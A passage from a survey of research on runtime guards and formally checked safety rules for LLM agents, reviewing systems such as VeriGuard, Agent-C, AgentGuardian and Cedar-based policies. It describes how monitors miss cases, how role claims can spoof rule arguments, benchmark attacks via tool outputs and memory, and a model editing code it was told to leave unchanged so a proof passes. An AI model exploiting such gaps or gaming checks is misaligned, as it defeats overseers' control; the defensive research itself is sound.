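| F1 | 0.957 (0.85 to 0.99) | 0.842 (0.68 to 0.93) |

Even the low ends of AutoSpec's intervals are well above the expert rules' scores of 0.698 and 0.493, so AutoSpec probably improves on the rules it starts from. The comparison with the language-model classifier is less clear. AutoSpec still seems better for code, but for the robot the classifier scores 0.881, which is higher than AutoSpec's 0.842 and well within AutoSpec's interval.

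Precision would also be lower in normal use, where unsafe runs are probably much rarer than in these datasets. If 1% of household runs were unsafe and the rules blocked 14% of safe runs (the low end of the interval), about 94% of alarms would be false.

### What a labelled dataset can check

AutoSpec's checker has all its cases from the start, whereas the checker in program sketching searched tens of thousands of inputs for one that the synthesizer hadn't seen. AutoSpec's counterexamples identify the errors for the synthesizer to work on, but they add no information beyond the original labels. The procedure is hill-climbing, in which a program makes a change, keeps it if the score rises, and stops when it finds no further improvement.

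The score on the labelled traces therefore never falls, and the same input always produces the same rules. Ma and colleagues also state that no single edit could improve the final rules, but this doesn't follow from the algorithm, because AutoSpec tries only edits that use nominated predicates. These properties concern the labelled traces and don't guarantee how the rules will perform on runs outside the dataset.

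Ma and colleagues point out that the remaining errors show where the library needs a new predicate. But errors may also remain because the search stopped too early. This probably happened for the household robot, where the score was still rising when AutoSpec reached its limit of five rounds.

The vocabulary limit gives a way to tell these explanations apart. If every event in an unsafe trace has the same predicate values as some event in a safe trace, no rule can catch the unsafe trace without a false alarm, so more searching won't help. Otherwise some rule could classify the trace correctly, though it might be too specific to work on new runs. Ma and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors fall into each group.

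*Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, a 2026 case study, describes a guard for coding agents that searched commands for forbidden text. It blocked a harmless documentation edit because the commit message quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm recurred weeks later. The guard was missing a predicate for whether the agent is running a command or quoting it, which text matching alone can't determine.

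### VEPA: testing rules on later events

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tests its rules on events that arrive after the system has learned those rules. A language model first converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of data, the recipient and whether the user authorized the action. A rule might refuse an action if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organization. Other rules explicitly allow actions.

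After each batch of events, VEPA receives labels for half of them. A second language model proposes up to 30 revisions of the rules, and an ordinary program rejects any revision in which an "allow" rule and a "refuse" rule could apply to the same event. Because every field in an event record has a finite list of values, the program can prove this for all possible records, but it proves only that the rules don't contradict each other. VEPA then chooses a revision that balances fixing errors against preserving earlier correct decisions.

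A new rule takes effect only after enough labelled events support it. If none contradict it, 13 are enough. With 13, the median estimate of the rule's error rate falls below 5%, so there is still almost a 50% chance that the true rate is above 5%. For 95% confidence, the same formula would require 58 events. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the estimate may be too optimistic, because the supporting events can include the ones the language model used to write the rule.

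On a mixture of three benchmarks, VEPA reached an F1 of 0.86 on new events. RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, scored 0.79, and LiSA, which stores its lessons in ordinary language, scored 0.80. These scores cover only events to which VEPA's active rules applied. On the separate benchmarks, active rules eventually covered between 80% and 89% of events. When the researchers reversed 10% of the labels at random, VEPA's score fell to 0.81.

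Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often a revision broke decisions that had been correct. VEPA's revisions did so in 3.8% of cases and RIPPER's in 12.7%. Removing the check for contradictions lowered F1 by 0.13, more than removing any other part they tested. However, the check can't correct a mistake by the language model that fills in the records, and VEPA can't learn a rule that needs a field missing from its records.

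### AgentGuardian: learning from safe runs only

Unsafe examples are often scarce. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, learn rules from normal use alone and block whatever differs from it. Their system records an agent during a trial period in which, they assume, nobody misuses it. It then learns three kinds of limit for each tool:

- The order of tool calls must follow a path that occurred in the trial.
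- Numerical values, such as the length of the input and the time of day, must stay within limits based on the trial.
- Text inputs must match a pattern that a language model derives from groups of similar inputs.

Abaev and colleagues tested this on a research assistant and an IT support agent, with 60 trial runs for each. The rules caught 18 of 20 runs with malicious or invalid inputs and blocked 8 of 80 normal ones. The rules also stopped six other normal runs in which the agent had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. The researchers count these six separately, but a user would have seen 14 of 80 legitimate requests fail. With only 20 bad runs, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 30%. Some of the bad inputs were also easy to recognize, such as an email address with two @ signs.

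One of the printed rules shows why people need to read the result. According to its caption, the rule lets the research assistant read text files only in two folders, Cars and AI. But the pattern has three alternatives, and the third matches any path without spaces, so the rule allows any such text file, including files outside the working folder. Someone who knows the notation can find this mistake in a minute, but the caption would mislead everyone else.

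The same rule allows file reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, apparently because those were the earliest and latest times in the trial. It would block a request at 21:00 for no safety reason. A loop like AutoSpec's would treat that block as a false alarm and relax the condition. AgentGuardian can update its rules periodically from new runs, but it doesn't search for counterexamples.

Rules learned from normal use can also depend on the model that produced the runs. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, a list of permitted actions learned from one language model's runs blocked 50% to 90% of harmless Slack runs by two others, Llama and Mistral. Updating an agent's model could therefore make the rules unusable even if the agent's tools and tasks stayed the same.

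### AIR: a language model writes the rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) keeps AgentSpec's general format but states the conditions in ordinary language. For example, one rule applies when an agent runs Python code, and its condition is that the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. After each relevant tool call, the agent's own language model decides whether the condition is true. If it is, the agent tries to repair the damage and then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

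This avoids a fixed list of predicates, but no program can then check whether two rules conflict or whether one covers another. It is also slower. AIR increased the household robot's running time by 44% on safe tasks, whereas AgentSpec's predicates take milliseconds.

Xiao and colleagues first tested incident rules written by people, then had GPT-5 write new ones from three sample rules and some risky tasks. With GPT-5's rules, AIR detected 85% of incidents for the code agent, 96% for the household robot and 89% for a web-browsing agent. The blocking rules that the agents wrote afterwards prevented a recurrence in about 90% of cases.

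Xiao and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's rules were too specific and others too abstract. The condition "put metal fork in microwave" misses other dangerous objects, while "Microwave may cause a fire hazard" doesn't identify the dangerous action and can lead to false alarms. GPT-5 also generated impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers conclude that people need to review the rules.

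A single accident doesn't show how general a rule should be. A fire caused by a fork in a microwave could justify a ban on forks, on metal objects or on using the microwave at all. A safe run with a potato would show that banning the microwave is too broad, and an accident with a metal spoon would show that banning only forks is too narrow. AutoSpec uses both safe runs and accidents. AIR writes new rules only after accidents, so a false alarm doesn't lead it to narrow a rule.

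The false-alarm results leave it unclear how serious this is. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks, including one with a potato in the microwave, but that test used hand-written incident rules. It also raised none on 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent failed 27 of those for unrelated reasons.

Another approach is to make the language model state exceptions from the start. *AgentGuard* (2026) learns rules for coding agents from failed runs, and each rule has fields for when it applies, what it forbids, its exceptions and what to do instead. In one example, an agent fixing a bug may not change the test that exposes it, unless the task is to correct the test. The fields make a rule's intended limits easier to see, but a rule with every field filled in can still be wrong. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) restricted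 language models to a formal grammar for driving rules, but some of the revisions were still too cautious and risked fitting only the recorded data.

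## Experiments that turn written policies into formally checked rules

AutoSpec needs labelled runs, but many organizations already have a written policy, such as a shop's refund terms or a hospital's list of who may see which records. A language model can translate the policy into both an enforceable rule and a specification for that rule. A prover then checks the rule against the specification and returns counterexamples, which the model uses to repair the rule. A successful proof covers every input, including those that no recorded run contains. But the specification is also a model's translation, and the proof doesn't establish that it matches the policy.

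### How VeriGuard writes and proves a rule

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, built a loop of this kind at Google. The user describes the agent and makes a request in ordinary language, for example that the agent must not send email outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, a list of the arguments the function needs, and a list of constraints in the form of if-then statements. The draft then goes through three stages:

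1. In validation, a model looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions and turns them into questions. The user answers them, or, if no user is available, a model picks the most plausible answers.
2. In testing, a model writes test cases for typical and unusual inputs and revises the function until it passes them all or reaches a limit on attempts.
3. In the proof stage, a model translates the if-then statements into the notation of Nagini, a program that proves properties of Python code without running it. If the proof fails, the model receives Nagini's error or counterexample and tries again.

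Nagini proves statements called Hoare triples. The triple {P} c {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before the program c runs, the postcondition Q is true afterwards. In the version that Miculicich and colleagues use, the program must also finish.

Suppose only physicians may read a hospital's diagnosis table. The function receives a role and a table and sets "allow" to true or false. One triple for it is

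{table = "diagnosis"} allow := policy(role, table) {allow → role = "physician"}

where → means "implies". If the first draft also admits nurses, the prover can return the case of a nurse who requests the diagnosis table. The precondition is true there and the postcondition is false. The model removes the nurses, and the proof then succeeds for every possible role, including roles that nobody thought to test.

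A function that denies every request would also satisfy this triple. To exclude it, the specification needs another triple, which guarantees that physicians get access:

{table = "diagnosis" ∧ role = "physician"} allow := policy(role, table) {allow}

VeriGuard's prompt tells the model to cover both allowed and denied cases, but the prover can't tell whether the model has forgotten one.

### What VeriGuard achieved on three benchmarks

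Agent Security Bench attacks agents through the user's request, tool outputs, their memory and hidden triggers in their planning. The table gives averages over these four kinds of attack. The judge is a language model that receives the same information as VeriGuard and decides directly whether an action breaks the policy.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed: no defense | Judge | VeriGuard | Tasks completed: no defense | Judge | VeriGuard |
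|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 0% | 0% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 68.4% | 85.1% |

(Three of the averages printed in the paper are four to six points lower than the results for the four attacks imply, so the table gives recalculated values for the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash and for GPT-4.1 with no defense and with the judge.)

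The other two benchmarks measure only whether a system allows and denies the right requests, not whether the agent completes its task. On EICU-AC, which tests access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no mistakes. On Mind2Web-SC, which bars certain users from certain actions on websites, it caught 99% to 100% of the violations, depending on the model, and 5% to 9% of its denials were false alarms.

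These results provide little evidence about the value of the proof. When Miculicich and colleagues added the stages one at a time, the first draft of the rule cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%, and validation and testing cut it to zero before Nagini had proved anything. The judge, which uses no proof, also stopped every attack. A proof should help most with rare inputs that the tests miss, and this benchmark apparently contains few of them.

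With VeriGuard, the agent completes more tasks than with the judge, but how many it completes depends heavily on the response to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed no tasks when a violation ended the whole task, and 44.6% when only the offending tool call was blocked. When the agent was told which policy it had broken and asked for a new plan, it completed 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. VeriGuard combines the last two responses. With this combination, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed the 63.3% of tasks shown in the table.

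### Two links that the proof doesn't cover

A model writes the function and the specification from the same request, so it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose the hospital's policy lets nurses read diagnoses in an emergency. If the model leaves this exception out of both the function and the specification, the two agree and the proof succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user checking the constraints by hand. But a user who approves the if-then statements may not have seen the formal conditions that Nagini proves, because a model translates the statements into those conditions.

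After a failed proof, VeriGuard may revise either the function or the constraints, so its loop, unlike ordinary CEGIS, can change the specification. A model could therefore make the proof succeed by weakening the specification.

An experiment in *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this risk is real. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add annotations that would help a prover verify a given program, without changing the program. On one benchmark, 8.1% of the outputs changed it anyway. The prover accepted 76.8% of the outputs, but only 73.7% both passed and left the program unchanged. Banerjee and colleagues solved the problem with a separate check that compares the two versions of the program. A team using VeriGuard could similarly freeze the constraints once a person has approved them.

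The other unproved step happens at run time, when a language model reads the agent's prompt, its output and any other context, and fills in the function's arguments. The proof shows only that the function decides correctly for the arguments it receives. If someone writes "I'm covering for Dr. Lee today" and the model enters "physician" as the role, the function allows a request that the hospital forbids, because its decision is correct for a physician.

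An example in VeriGuard's instructions shows how easily this can go wrong. The input text gives one recipient's email address but only the name of the other, Dona. The sample output still includes an address for Dona, so a rule against sending email outside the company would be checking a guessed address.

In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur in a system that checks an agent's actions while it works. A small language model extracted 398 values, such as phone numbers and account identifiers, from users' messages without error. This puts its error rate on similar messages below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. Ordinary code read the names and arguments of 14,587 tool calls, also without error. These results are encouraging, but extracting a phone number is much easier than determining whether a user has consented to something.

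If the model finds no value, interwhen skips the check and lets the agent continue. That is a reasonable default for helping an agent finish its work, but a safety rule should probably block the action until the value is known.

### Agent-C: rules about the order of tool calls

Agent-C relies less on a model's reading of the conversation, because it takes its arguments from the tool calls themselves and looks up other facts in the database. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed its rule language for requirements such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Like LTLf, the language can express the order of events, but it can also compare values from different events. In simplified notation, one of its rules is

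before get_order_details(order): find_user_id_by_email(…) = owner(order)

An earlier call must have identified the customer, and that customer must own the order. Without the ownership check, any logged-in user could open another customer's order.

When the agent proposes a tool call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver then determines whether the run can still satisfy every rule. If it can't, Agent-C rejects the call before it takes effect. Agent-C can then return to the offending argument and generate a different one if the model is open-weight, but it has to ask a commercial model for a new call.

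Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the specification if no other process changes the database in the meantime. Like Schneider's monitors, Agent-C can't force an agent to perform an action that a rule requires later. It can only prevent the run from ending normally without that action.

The experiments tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays customers of a shop or an airline. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility is the share in which it both followed the policy and completed the task.

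| Agent | Retail: conformance | Retail: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec rules | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

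Agent-C rejects any call that would violate the specification, so its perfect conformance mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The utility figures are more informative and show that strict rules needn't make an agent less useful. But the stronger model gained much less, and Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C. Agent-C also increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task by 44%.

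In 17 further retail tasks, customers tried to get the agent to break the policy, for instance by cancelling someone else's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 29% of these tasks on its own and in none with Agent-C.

### When a model writes Agent-C's specification

People wrote the rules for these tests. In a separate experiment, Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's policy, a list of tools and one sample rule, and had it write the other rules. With these rules, an agent based on Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the hand-written rules.

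The two sets of rules scored equally but may not be equivalent. The customers in this test weren't trying to break the policy, so a rule with a gap could score as well as one without. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of the rule for looking up a customer's details. The hand-written version requires the logged-in customer to be the one whose details the agent requests. The model's version, as printed, appears to require only that somebody has logged in.

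The model's rule is also much longer, and most of the extra length has almost no effect. It contains six conditions, each of which requires the agent to look up the customer before a certain kind of change to an order, such as a cancellation or an exchange. The model joined them with "or". A condition about cancellations is automatically true in any run without a cancellation, so the whole group can be false only in a run that contains all six kinds of change. A reader could easily mistake these conditions for strict safeguards. Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct and describe the additions as extra checks that the rules for other tools already cover.

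People also make such mistakes when they write rules by hand. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The hand-written rule accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. Agent-C enforces the rule as written, so it would allow a refund to someone else's gift card, though the shop's software may still catch the error.

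### AutoSafeLTL: repairing a formula until it complies

In AutoSafeLTL the safety rule comes from people, and the model writes a formula for the task that the machine should carry out. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, applied it to driving directions. GPT-4 turns an instruction to drive 200 meters and then turn right into a formula φ in linear temporal logic, here for runs that never end. A tool then checks whether φ complies with the safety rule ψ:

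L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ)

L(φ) is the set of all runs that satisfy φ, so this condition, called language inclusion, means that every run that carries out the task also obeys the safety rule. The tool converts both formulas into automata and searches for a run that the task automaton accepts and the safety automaton rejects. In one call, the language model explains this counterexample and suggests a correction. In another, which also includes a description of the car's surroundings, it rewrites φ.

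Li and colleagues tested this on 50 sets of GPT-generated directions and one safety rule. Only one formula complied at first. The loop produced compliant formulas for 36 tasks, after six rounds on average. It produced none for the other 14, either because the tools failed or because no formula for the task could comply. The reported violation rate of 0% therefore covers only the 36. Without the explanations, the loop produced a formula for only about 5% of the tasks.

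The paper's main example shows how a repair can satisfy the checker and lose the task. Let p stand for "drive straight for 200 meters". The original formula contained F p, which means that the car must do this at some point. After three repairs, this part had become

F p ∨ G ¬p

or "the car does this at some point, or it never does". That is true of every possible run, so the car no longer has to drive the 200 meters, although the formula still mentions them.

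The safety rule in the example has a problem as well. With shorter names, it reads

G((straight ∨ right) → (right → straight → left)) → G(far ∧ arrived)

Li and colleagues describe the rule as a sequence of maneuvers, as if the arrow meant "and then". In logic the arrow means "if … then", which gives a very different rule. If a car never drives or turns, the part before the last arrow is true, so the rule requires the car to have arrived at every moment, which it hasn't. The repaired formula allows this run, so the printed formula doesn't comply with the printed rule. Either the tool checked different formulas, or an error occurred in the conversion to automata.

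### Lean and Dafny: proofs for verifiers and whole agents

Bhat and colleagues try to reduce how much people have to read. In one version of interwhen, a language model writes three things in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker: a specification of each rule in the policy, a small program that checks whether an action obeys the rule, and a proof that the program always agrees with the specification. People then need to check only the specification.

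On 114 customer-service tasks for a telephone company, an agent based on Qwen3-30B scored 32.2% alone, 83.8% with the automatically generated Lean programs, and 87.7% with Python programs that people had validated by hand.

However, most of the improvement came from adding to the written policy. Python checks derived from the policy alone raised the score only to 42.1%. Bhat and colleagues then studied some of the agent's runs and added rules for recurring failures, which raised the score to 71.1%. The rest of the improvement came from checking that the agent makes all the tool calls the customer's request requires.

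One of the failures came from a mistake in the policy, which let the agent add "at most 2GB" of data where the task required exactly 2 GB. A proof against the written policy would have succeeded despite this mistake, but recorded runs exposed it, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of evidence.

SEVerA extends the proof from the rule to the agent's whole program. A language model writes the program in Dafny, a language whose built-in prover checks it against preconditions and postconditions. The program may itself call language models, whose output is unpredictable, so it requests up to five outputs and uses the first one that passes a check. If none passes, it uses an answer that the prover has already shown to be acceptable. As with the shields for neural policies, the guarantee doesn't depend on the network, so developers can retrain the model without repeating the proof.

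Banerjee and colleagues tested this on the newer τ²-bench with Qwen3-8B, using Agent-C's checker to define which tool calls the policy allows:

| System | Retail: violations | Retail: tasks completed | Airline: violations | Airline: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76.3% | 11.3% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| Agent-C | 0% | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% |
| SEVerA without the policy constraints | 10.3% | 49.4% | 25.5% | 44.7% |
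| SEVerA | 0% | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% |

SEVerA argues that the constraints also guide the search toward better programs. This is plausible, but the evidence from these two domains is thin. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 97 retail and 38 airline tasks, so the constraints would account for only four more completed tasks in one domain and three in the other. SEVerA also takes the checker and the policy encoded in it as given, so a gap like the one in the gift-card rule would carry over into the proved program.

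### Cheaper proofs and doubtful specifications

Language models can now do much of the work a proof requires. Banerjee and colleagues used SEVerA to build agents that write program annotations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With these annotations, Dafny verified 97.0% of the programs in one test set, at about 18 seconds per program, and 89.1% in another, at about 26 seconds per program.

Those programs came with their specifications, but someone has to write the specification for a refund policy. The access-control tests by Vatsa and colleagues showed that a policy can pass every formal check and still be wrong. Faster proofs don't help if the specification is flawed.

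Proofs that take little effort can help if people use them to question the specification. A solver can test whether any part of a formula is always true. This test would have revealed the empty clause about driving 200 meters. A solver can also look for the shortest run that a condition blocks. For the six conditions in the model's customer-lookup rule, that run would contain six different changes to orders, and a reviewer would immediately see that something was wrong.

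Two people or models could also write the specification independently, and the solver could then search for a case on which the versions disagree, much as Roy and Huang's learner searches for distinguishing traces. For the two versions of the customer-lookup rule as printed, the solver could return a run in which one customer logs in and the agent opens another customer's details. A shop manager could judge that case without reading either formula. But if both writers overlook the same exception, the versions will agree on it and the solver won't expose the omission.

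## How much of a written policy can become rules: coverage studies and products in use

VeriGuard and Agent-C enforce requirements already selected as suitable for formal rules. A company's full policy also covers things like tone, honesty and good judgment. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed three full policies for language agents in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* and concluded that ordinary program code could enforce 74% of the requirements.

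### Finding policies precise enough to check

Hong and colleagues first collected 80 benchmarks that test whether tool-using agents behave safely or securely. In 49 of them, the agent receives no safety policy. Another 19 state only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. Seven contain requirements that someone could check against a trace, and the remaining five were unclear.

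In five of the seven, the requirements apply to every task. All five are for agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, and a fixed set of tools. The 74% figure therefore applies to policies that were already unusually precise.

The researchers also planned to write the missing policies for 20 benchmarks by working backwards from the expected answers, but those answers often conflicted. In one benchmark, a sales agent must say whether "this lead" should count as qualified. The agent is expected to refuse on privacy grounds when the question begins "considering recent discussions", but to answer normally when it begins "after assessing recent discussions". No sensible rule fits both cases, and a loop that learns from labelled cases would run into the same contradiction.

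### What ordinary code can enforce

Hong and colleagues chose two existing policies, one for an airline's customer-service agent (from τ²-bench) and one for an in-car voice assistant. They made a third for MedAgentBench, in which an agent looks up and edits electronic medical records.

Language models generated all 88 requirements of the medical policy. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of them directly. For the rest, GPT-5 produced 5,138 candidates through a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system can cause harm. The researchers sampled these at random, merged similar ones, sampled again and split compound ones, ending with 38. This procedure kept the researchers from favoring requirements that are easy to enforce, but no clinician reviewed the result.

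They then set aside sentences that only give information or that an agent's behavior can't fulfill. For each remaining sentence, they judged whether any of six mechanisms could enforce it.

| Policy | Candidates | Actual requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |

The most useful mechanism was checking a tool call before it runs, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. This alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline requirements and 47% of the medical ones. Most of the others needed only a fixed format, a scripted confirmation or a standard reply. Five of the 93 enforceable requirements, all medical, needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information. The limits of LTLf and finite automata therefore matter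 little for these three policies.

Nobody wrote code for ten of the medical requirements, because it would have required expert knowledge such as the right dosage units for each drug. Without those ten, the share falls from 74% to 66%. Both figures weight every requirement equally, so a rule about the wording of a summary counts as much as one about giving a drug to the wrong patient.

The requirements that code couldn't enforce were of four kinds:

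- The agent should adopt a certain tone, such as staying neutral on medical questions.
- It should not invent information.
- It should conduct a conversation in a certain order, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's.
- It should use common sense, for instance to decide whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

Rewording can make some of these enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is unambiguous and anyone can check it, but it would wrongly block the tool for a customer who writes "I would like compensation, please".

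### The effect on completed tasks

Hong and colleagues ran agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 with and without the coded rules. In both cases, the agents' instructions included the full written policy.

| Tasks and model | Runs that broke a coded rule, without enforcement | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
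| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With enforcement, violations are zero by construction, as with Agent-C, so the task results are more informative. The gains for the car assistant and the medical agent are statistically significant, but the airline test had only 50 tasks, and its gains could be due to chance. The medical gain is only three percentage points, and not significant, when the comparison uses the benchmark's original tools. Still, the rules clearly didn't ruin the agents' work. The researchers suggest that a blocked agent can try again in a permitted way because it receives an error message naming the broken requirement.

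The guarantee is weaker for 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools, because their rules need an extra argument that the language model supplies. To cancel a ticket, for example, the agent has to state the customer's identifier, which the code compares with the ticket owner's. If the agent enters the owner's identifier while talking to somebody else, the check passes. A login system outside the model could supply the identifier instead.

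### Generating the medical rules automatically

Hong and colleagues coded 23 of the 88 medical requirements by hand. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried to have a language model write rules for the same policy. All three work for Sondera, which makes the software they tested.

Their rules are in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule. The language has no loops and, as AWS points out in *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, its rules can't open files or use the network. A simplified rule from the medical set reads

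forbid post_medication_request unless user_confirmed_allergy_check

The system of Mondl and colleagues produces such rules in a loop:

1. A program lists the agent's tools and their arguments, so that the rules can refer only to things that exist.
2. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, writes a set of rules from the policy and the agent's instructions.
3. A "hard critic", made up of Cedar's own checking tools, looks for syntax errors, unknown names, rules that can never apply and rules that conflict.
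4. A "soft critic", which consists of two calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the written policy.
5. The first model receives the criticism and revises the rules.

Half of the critic is a language model because the policy exists only in English. To return a counterexample, a prover would need a formal statement of which requests the hospital allows, which is what the loop is meant to produce. The hard critic can establish that a rule is well formed, but not that it matches the policy's meaning. As *Position* (2026) argues, a learned judge in this role makes the guarantee probabilistic. Mondl and colleagues describe their rules as formally verified, but this applies only to the properties the hard critic checks.

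### What a block rate of 89 out of 89 means

To test the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of medical agents and counted the runs in which the rules would have blocked at least one call. In some runs, the agents had used generic web requests to read and write records. In others, they had used named tools, with or without the hand-coded rules. The table shows the results for 300 ordinary tasks in each setting. The last column is their total for all runs minus their total for runs with a write.

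| Setting | Runs with an attempted write: blocked | Runs without one: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic web requests | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Named tools | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Named tools and hand-coded rules | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |

High block rates alone don't show that the rules from Mondl and colleagues cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones, though the researchers take them as a sign of this. A single rule that forbids every write would have scored 100% in the middle column. None of the 300 tasks is designed to make the agent break the policy, and some require a write, such as an order for medication. Nobody labelled the blocked runs as safe or unsafe, so the rules' precision can't be calculated. The researchers also didn't measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the rules, and a replay can't show whether a blocked agent would have corrected its call and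 carried on. They warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to turn protection off.

The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any write. If the agents changed medical records without asking, those blocks were right. But both rules test the same yes-or-no value, which comes from a separate program that searches the conversation for a restatement and a confirmation. If that program misses a confirmation, the rules block a harmless write.

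Another rule fired 280 times and is almost certainly too strict. It requires every order for a service, such as a lab test, to have the priority "stat", the hospital term for "immediately". The written policy doesn't require this. Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy the requirement from the server that Hong and colleagues had built for the experiment. An older clause of the policy, which also became a rule, forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. On a routine order, any priority the agent sets therefore breaks one of the two rules, so it can only leave the priority out. The rules are over 400 lines apart in the same file. A checker with one labelled example of a routine order would have found the problem.

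Mondl and colleagues also never state how many of the 88 requirements their rules cover, though they claim wider coverage. They print 39 "forbid" rules, of which 19 have a label that traces them to the written policy and 20 come from the server. One rule can cover several requirements, so the rules may cover more than the 23 requirements that people coded by hand, but the block rates don't establish this. The block rates aren't consistently higher than the violation rates under the hand-coded rules, although the paper says they are. With generic web requests, the Cedar rules blocked 30% of ordinary runs, while the hand-coded rules found violations in 39%.

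Cedar keeps no history, so a separate program has to evaluate any condition that depends on earlier events. For example, "user_confirmed_allergy_check" becomes true when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none". A doctor who reads the Cedar rule would probably assume that the confirmation is detected more reliably.

### Results across the wider literature

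Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in language agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They rated the evidence for two of their nine main claims "moderate" and for the other seven "very low". A "very low" rating means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. Most of the claims rest on one study in a narrow domain, and no independently replicated study at several sites supports any of them.

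Their most relevant findings are about how accurately models translate natural language into formal languages. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatical in 96% of cases but correct in only 25%, and the best model trained for the purpose was correct in 34%. For temporal logic, one study found that between 44% and 86% of translations were correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguous wording. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. But a hard critic does not detect a translation that is grammatical but wrong. Dantas and colleagues list counterexample-guided checking of translations as a direction for future research.

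One person did the original screening for the review. Three of its authors later checked the work and found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed.

### AgentCore Policy

AWS sells AgentCore Policy, which applies Cedar rules to language agents. AWS previewed it in December 2025 and made it generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call and allows or denies it according to the customer's rules. Customers can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English for a model to translate. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the product then uses automated reasoning to check for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

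A worked example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains the kind of error that such checks can easily miss. The written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule has the condition

amount < 500

and therefore denies a refund of exactly $500. The rule is grammatical and possible to satisfy. The mistake becomes visible only when someone compares it with the English sentence or tries the case of a $500 refund.

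In mid-2026 AWS added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules that depend on earlier events in a session. It can require an approval before a payment, limit the number of refunds per hour or cap a running total. However, Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on rules that use the new operators, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

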